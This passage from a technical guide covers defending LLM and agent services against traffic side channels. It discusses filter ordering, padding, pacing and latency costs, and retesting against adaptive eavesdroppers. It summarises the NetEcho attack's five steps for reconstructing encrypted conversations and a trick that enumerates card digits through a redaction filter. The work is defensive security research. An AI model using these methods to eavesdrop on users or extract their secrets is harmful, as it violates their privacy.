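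Developers may choose the faster mode for reasons unrelated to security. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a popular programming toolkit, addresses complaints that text from Azure arrives slowly and in big chunks. It includes a suggestion from users to switch the content filter from the default to Asynchronous Filter. That fixes the display, but end users may then see text before the filter has checked it. Microsoft initially restricted the asynchronous mode to approved customers, but now any customer can turn it on.

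Default settings may also leave the output unchecked. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes a gateway, software that relays requests between an application and a model. The gateway can send the output to Amazon's guardrail in batches of, for example, 50 tokens, but it checks only the input unless an operator changes the default setting.

### What a guardrail reveals when it fires

A guardrail that prevents a content leak can create a side-channel leak, because it changes the stream when it detects something. SentGuard stops an unsafe answer early. On one test set, it needed an average of 4.7% of the answer to classify it and saved about 451 tokens. An eavesdropper who knows how long such answers usually are could easily notice one that ends so soon. The longer `content_filter` code at the end of a blocked Azure stream can also reveal that the answer was blocked.

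Redaction leaves a gap in the stream. While the model writes a long key, the filter keeps replacing it with the same short marker and has nothing new to release. At 50 tokens a second, an 80-token key causes a pause of about 1.6 seconds, which both the user and an eavesdropper can see. Self-Sanitize also pauses while the model reads its new instruction, which allows the model to resume with "uh" or "hmm" to show that it has reconsidered. None of these papers measured how reliably an eavesdropper could detect such events, but the pauses are long compared with the timing differences that attackers already exploit.

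Some ways of saving time make this leak worse. A hold-back buffer delays every answer by the same number of characters, so on its own it reveals nothing about the content. Holding text back only when it looks like the start of a secret would reduce the delay, but the pauses would show where the agent wrote something resembling one. Releasing text a sentence at a time makes each chunk as long as its sentence, so the chunk sizes reveal the structure of the answer.

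Padding and fixed-rate release hide these signals from a network observer only if a blocked answer has the standard length and ends the same way as any other.

A user who can read the answer can still see that something was redacted, so a filter that searches for exact values can reveal them. Suppose an agent's filter removes the last four digits of a customer's card wherever they appear. Someone who has taken over the customer's account can ask the agent to list every number from 0000 to 9999, and the filter will blank out only the card's digits. A random 40-character key is safe from this attack because there are too many candidates to list. For short secrets, the filter should match the context instead of the value, for example by removing any four digits that follow "card ending in", whether or not they are correct.

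## Combining the defences within a latency budget and retesting them

The defences can undo each other if a builder applies them in the wrong order. A filter that removes a password after the server has padded the reply shortens it again, and a guardrail that runs after the pacing step adds its own pauses to the stream. Each defence also adds delay, and an agent that makes many model calls can incur that delay many times.

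### The order of operations

For each piece of data that leaves the agent, the order is:

1. Strip the tool result before the model reads it, so that the model has nothing private to paraphrase.
2. Check what the model writes, and redact any secret that remains.
3. Put the checked text into the standard format and pad it. Redaction changes the length of the text, so padding has to come afterwards.
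4. Release the padded chunks on a fixed schedule.

Pacing comes last because a timer hides only the delays that happen before it, such as the furniture shop's fraud check or the pause while a filter redacts a long key. Nothing after the timer should alter the chunks, because a proxy that merges or compresses them can bring back differences in size and timing.

Stripping and checking apply wherever data passes to a new recipient, but padding and pacing help only on links that an outsider can watch. Each customer still needs a separate cache, because a client can discard the dummy chunks and time the real text.

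### A budget for 20 model calls

Suppose the shop's agent handles a complicated complaint with 20 model calls in sequence, which is a heavy but not extreme task. Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, found that Microsoft's Deep Research agent averaged 9.38 model calls per user request. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, found that on a general-purpose agent platform the median user-started task needed only 2 calls, but one in ten needed at least 12 and one in a hundred at least 39.

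Sixteen of the shop's 20 calls go to a small model in the same data centre as the agent. Three go over the internet to a larger model that the shop runs elsewhere. In the last call, the small model writes the answer that streams to the customer. An outsider can therefore watch the traffic from only four calls. If pacing adds 100 milliseconds to a call, pacing only these four adds 0.4 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for all 20.

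The table extends this to the other defences. All its figures are illustrative. They assume that:

- the first 19 calls each produce 200 tokens and the last produces 400, at 80 tokens a second;
- the first token takes 0.4 seconds when the prompt's opening is in the cache and 2 seconds when it isn't;
- the 19 tool calls take 1.5 seconds each.

Without any defence, the task takes 89 seconds.

| Defence | Delay each time | Applied everywhere | Applied where needed |
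|---|---|---|---|
| Strip tool results | 5 ms per tool call | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Search outputs for patterns | 5 ms per model call | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Check outputs with a guardrail model | 36 ms per model call | 0.7 s | Under 0.1 s (final answer only) |
| Separate caches | 1.6 s on the first call to each model | 3.2 s | None (customers share the public instructions) |
| Padding | Under 1 ms per model call | Under 0.1 s | Under 0.1 s |
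| Pacing | 100 ms per model call | 2.0 s | 0.4 s |
| Total | | 6.1 s | 0.6 s |

Applying every defence everywhere adds about 7% to the task's running time, while applying each only where it is needed adds less than 1%. Letting customers share a cached copy of the agent's public instructions saves the most time.

Poor routing can add more latency than all the selective defences together. Arya and colleagues found that consecutive calls to the same model reused 89% of their context from the cache when they reached the same deployment (installation of the model), but only 29% when the second call went to another deployment in the region. In the shop's example, a single cache miss can add as much as 1.6 seconds.

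The 100-millisecond figure also holds only if the pacing schedule is at least as fast as the model. The four exposed calls produce 1,000 tokens in total. At 40 tokens a second, they would take 12.5 seconds longer, and pacing all 20 calls at that rate would add 52.5 seconds.

A fixed delay of 2 seconds hardly matters on a long task. It would add 0.4% to the median task in *AgentCgroup* (2026), which took 8.1 minutes. A slow streaming schedule lengthens the task in proportion to the time the model spends writing, which varies widely between agents. Model inference took 71% to 98% of the running time in *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), but 40% to 45% in *AgentCgroup*, where the running time included starting the agent.

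### Requests and slow tools

The shop also has to hide the size of its requests to the larger model. Zheng and colleagues measured a median input of 70,026 tokens, or roughly 315 kilobytes at 4.5 bytes per token. But the median request had 98.1% of its input already in the cache. If the larger model's server keeps the earlier text, the agent can send only what is new, about 1,300 tokens or 6 kilobytes.

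The shop runs both ends of this link, so it can keep a channel open for the whole task and send 20 kilobytes a second in each direction, whether or not there is data to send. At that rate, six kilobytes take 0.3 seconds, which adds 0.9 seconds over the three calls. Sending the full 315 kilobytes would take about 16 seconds per call. The channel uses roughly 1.8 megabytes each way over 89 seconds.

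A shop that used an outside provider could pad its own requests and turn off streaming for the intermediate calls, but the size and timing of the replies would still depend on the provider.

Slow tools make it hard to choose a standard length for the customer's stream. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that a tool call took 16.8 seconds on average. With Claude, 70% of calls finished in under a second, while the 4.9% that took over a minute accounted for 92% of the total tool time. A standard length that covered the slowest task would therefore waste a lot of traffic on the others.

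The shop could instead allow stream lengths of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes and extend each stream to the next allowed length. With five possible lengths, the duration reveals at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits per task. The stream for the 89-second task would last 2 minutes and use about 190 kilobytes, but the customer would still have the answer after about 90 seconds.

### Choices for three settings

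The right combination depends mainly on who is waiting for the output and who can watch it.

| | Consumer chat service | Company agent on its own network | Background agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who waits | A person reading as the text arrives | An employee waiting for a finished task | Nobody |
| Streaming | On, at a fixed rate | Off between steps, on for the final answer | Off |
| Output check | Each sentence, while the model writes the next | Patterns inside the network, a guardrail model on what leaves | The whole output, once |
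| Padding | Every chunk, and the total length | Only links that an outsider can watch | The whole message, to one size |
| Main cost | Bandwidth | Finding out which links an outsider can watch | A delay that affects no one |

In a consumer chat service, the wait for the first text matters most. At 80 tokens a second, holding back a 10-token sentence and checking it for 36 milliseconds delays the first text by about 0.16 seconds, and a 100-millisecond schedule adds another 0.05 seconds on average. Few users would object to that. Chat services also make fewer calls than agents. Arya and colleagues counted 2.49 per user request in Microsoft's enterprise chat service, so an extra 100 milliseconds on each would add about a quarter of a second.

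A company agent has fewer exposed links, but the builder has to find them. An employee working from a hotel connects over an outside network, and a monitoring service run by another company receives whatever the agent logs. Colleagues on the office network may also be observers, and if so, the stream to each employee needs padding and pacing even inside the building.

On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, automated triggers started 35.8% of tasks, and 99% of those tasks finished within 5.1 minutes. An operator of such background agents could therefore hold each result, check it once, pad it to a fixed size and send it exactly six minutes after the task began. This would hide nearly all the variation in running time without any streaming. If an agent reports only when it finds a problem, an observer can infer the problem from the fact that a message was sent, so the agent should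 send a message of the same size after every run.

Random padding is a poor choice here because an eavesdropper can average it out over many runs of a recurring job. On the platform, 88.3% of recurring tasks belonged to groups of jobs that typically repeated at least every 30 minutes. A job that runs every half hour gives an eavesdropper 48 runs to record each day.

### Retesting with an attacker who adapts

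The builder then has to repeat the baseline tests with every defence switched on and retrain the classifiers, because an old classifier's score can fall sharply even without an added defence. Pouryousef and colleagues identified the tasks of agent teams with 83% accuracy when they trained and tested on teams with the same structure. Accuracy fell to 52% when they trained on teams whose members talked directly to each other and tested on teams that worked through a central planner, or the reverse.

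Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 review that used newer attacks to retest nine supposedly efficient defences against website fingerprinting. It found that most did not provide the protection their designers had claimed.

*Adaptive Traffic Camouflage* (2026), a study of defences for internet-connected devices, offers a useful template for retesting. Its weakest attacker trains only on undefended traffic. In the main test, a new attacker trains from scratch on undefended traffic and traffic from the defence under test, then tries to classify defended recordings it has not seen. Another test uses the same attacker, without further training, on a fresh random run of the defence. If its score drops sharply, it had probably learned the noise in one set of recordings. A further attacker trains first on undefended traffic and keeps updating as defended traffic arrives, which is closer to what an eavesdropper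 would do after a provider changes its service.

For an agent, the retest can follow the baseline rules on where to record traffic, which signals to test and how to report results for rare targets, with four additions:

1. Record everything the application sends, not only the answer. Zhang and colleagues, who built AgentPrint, saw some agents' web pages make several more requests after the conversation had ended.
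2. Train more than one kind of classifier. On the largest data set in *Whisper Leak*, the BERT-based classifier clearly beat the other two.
3. Repeat the training with, say, 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 recordings. If the score is still rising at the largest size, the true leak is bigger than the test shows.
4. Combine several recordings of the same task or user, because small leaks add up.

### NetEcho

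The NetEcho attack shows how much an attacker can recover from services that already have some protection. In *NETECHO*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted language-model applications into seven types and judged that only one, the chatbots that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google host themselves, had a complete defence. Those chatbots both batch and pad, so an eavesdropper sees only packets of several thousand bytes. The researchers attacked the other six types.

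The attack uses two measurements from the encrypted traffic: how many tokens arrive together, and how many characters each token or group contains. It has five steps:

1. The attacker signs up as an ordinary user, sends thousands of prompts, and records the text and traffic of every conversation.
2. A classifier learns to name a conversation's topic from its traffic, and a second model learns to match traffic to text. Given the victim's traffic, they retrieve the most similar conversations from the attacker's collection.
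3. A language model on the attacker's computer writes a likely answer, using the retrieved conversations as examples. The attacker restricts it to words whose lengths fit the victim's traffic.
4. A reasoning model uses the answer and the examples to guess the victim's prompt.
5. The attacker sends the guesses to the real service, compares their traffic with the victim's, and keeps the closer matches as examples for the next of three rounds.

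The victims' conversations came from two data sets, one of medical questions and one of legal clauses. Each had ten topics, so guessing the topic would succeed 10% of the time. A conversation counted as recovered when the reconstructed prompt and answer were, on average, at least 50% similar to the originals.

| Type of service | Defence on the link to the user | Topic identified (medical, legal) | Conversation recovered (medical, legal) |
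|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own chatbot | None | 98%, 93% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepSeek's API | 1 to 3 tokens per packet | 94%, 89% | 93%, 90% |
| OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's own chatbots | Batching and padding | Not attacked | Not attacked |
| GPT-4o's API | About 2 tokens per packet | 73%, 81% | 96%, 94% |
| Chatbot built on a GPT model's API | None | 92%, 89% | 100%, 100% |
| Chatbot behind a service that pads its API | None | 92%, 90% | 97%, 100% |
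| API on a self-run model server | Several tokens per packet | 87%, 86% | 79%, 95% |

The researchers ran the last two types on their own server. The chatbot built on a GPT model leaked more than GPT-4o's API because its web software undid the API's grouping by sending text to the user one token at a time. Many companies build products this way.

Zhang and colleagues report that NetEcho recovered about 70% of the information in each conversation. This figure averages similarity scores for characters, phrases and meaning, so it does not mean that the attacker could read 70% of the words. Judging by the published scores, the retrieved examples alone would have averaged about 60%. For medical prompts, which all followed one template, the full attack raised the average only from about 80% to 83%. The retrieved medical conversations already averaged 69% across prompts and answers, so the 50% threshold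 for recovery was low.

Even so, the attack sometimes came close to the real wording. For medical answers from the chatbot built on a GPT model, character-level similarity rose from 0.32 for the retrieved examples to 0.85 after the attack. For GPT-4o's API, where the attacker knew only the combined length of each pair of tokens, similarity reached 0.47.

The NetEcho attacker also had to know which application and model the victim used, have access to the same application, and know the range of topics. The attacker's 5,000 to 10,000 practice conversations came from the same data sets as the victims', so they resembled the victims' conversations much more than a stranger's would. Every victim discussed one of the known topics, so the tests did not measure the false-positive rate for ordinary traffic.

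These conditions are easier to meet inside a company. In the researchers' example, the attacker is a co-worker who uses the same application and monitors a public network. The attack cost only $55 in API fees and took about 230 hours of GPU time. A larger test used 100 legal topics and 80,000 unevenly distributed conversations, which cost $1,000 to collect. The classifier still named the topic 92% of the time for the chatbot and 80% for the API.

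Zhang and colleagues simulated two stronger defences and found that padding left the attack with only token counts to learn from. On GPT-4o's API, the attack then identified the topic of 11% of medical questions and 10% of legal ones, no better than guessing. On DeepSeek's API, it still identified 73% and 54%, because that model writes several tokens at once when the text is predictable. Padding would therefore have been enough for GPT-4o's API but not for DeepSeek's.

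Adding up to 20% more packets as decoys lowered the classifier's topic accuracy by only about 2% on average. With 50% more, accuracy fell to about 24% on DeepSeek's API but stayed at 90% for legal conversations with the chatbot built on a GPT model. Doubling the packets lowered accuracy on those legal conversations to 39%. The researchers do not state whether they retrained the classifier on traffic with decoys, so an attacker who did might identify topics more accurately.

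Optional settings need their own retest because they can increase leakage. For example, an API setting that returns the probability of each token, which developers use for debugging, also repeats the token as a list of byte values. Each chunk's size then reveals more about its text than the token's length alone would.

### What providers did after Whisper Leak

Whether an operator has to add these defences depends partly on what its provider already does. *Whisper Leak* was held back until November 2025 to give 28 providers, notified from June onward, time to respond. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September, and Microsoft in October across the models it hosts on Azure, after rating the problem as moderately severe. Other providers declined to deploy fixes, for various reasons, and several never replied despite repeated messages. The paper does not name them.

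Microsoft directly verified only its own fix. It advised users to choose providers that had deployed protections, but a provider missing from that list of four may still protect some of its products. According to NetEcho's survey, Anthropic's and Google's own chatbots used padding and batching in 2025, while their APIs relied on batching.

The two studies disagree about OpenAI's API. Zhang and colleagues say it groups tokens without padding, and name Cloudflare as the only company they know of that claims to pad an API. OpenAI had added its padding field that August, so the GPT-4o results probably reflect the service before the change. OpenAI's API still pads by default. The information on xAI, Mistral and Microsoft is from November 2025, and any of them may have changed how they serve their models since then.

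An operator can test a provider's current behaviour by asking the model to repeat a line that alternates very short and very long words while recording the encrypted packets. If packet sizes follow the word lengths, the provider isn't padding the packets. If the sizes look random, the operator can average 50 recordings of the same line to see whether the pattern of word lengths reappears.
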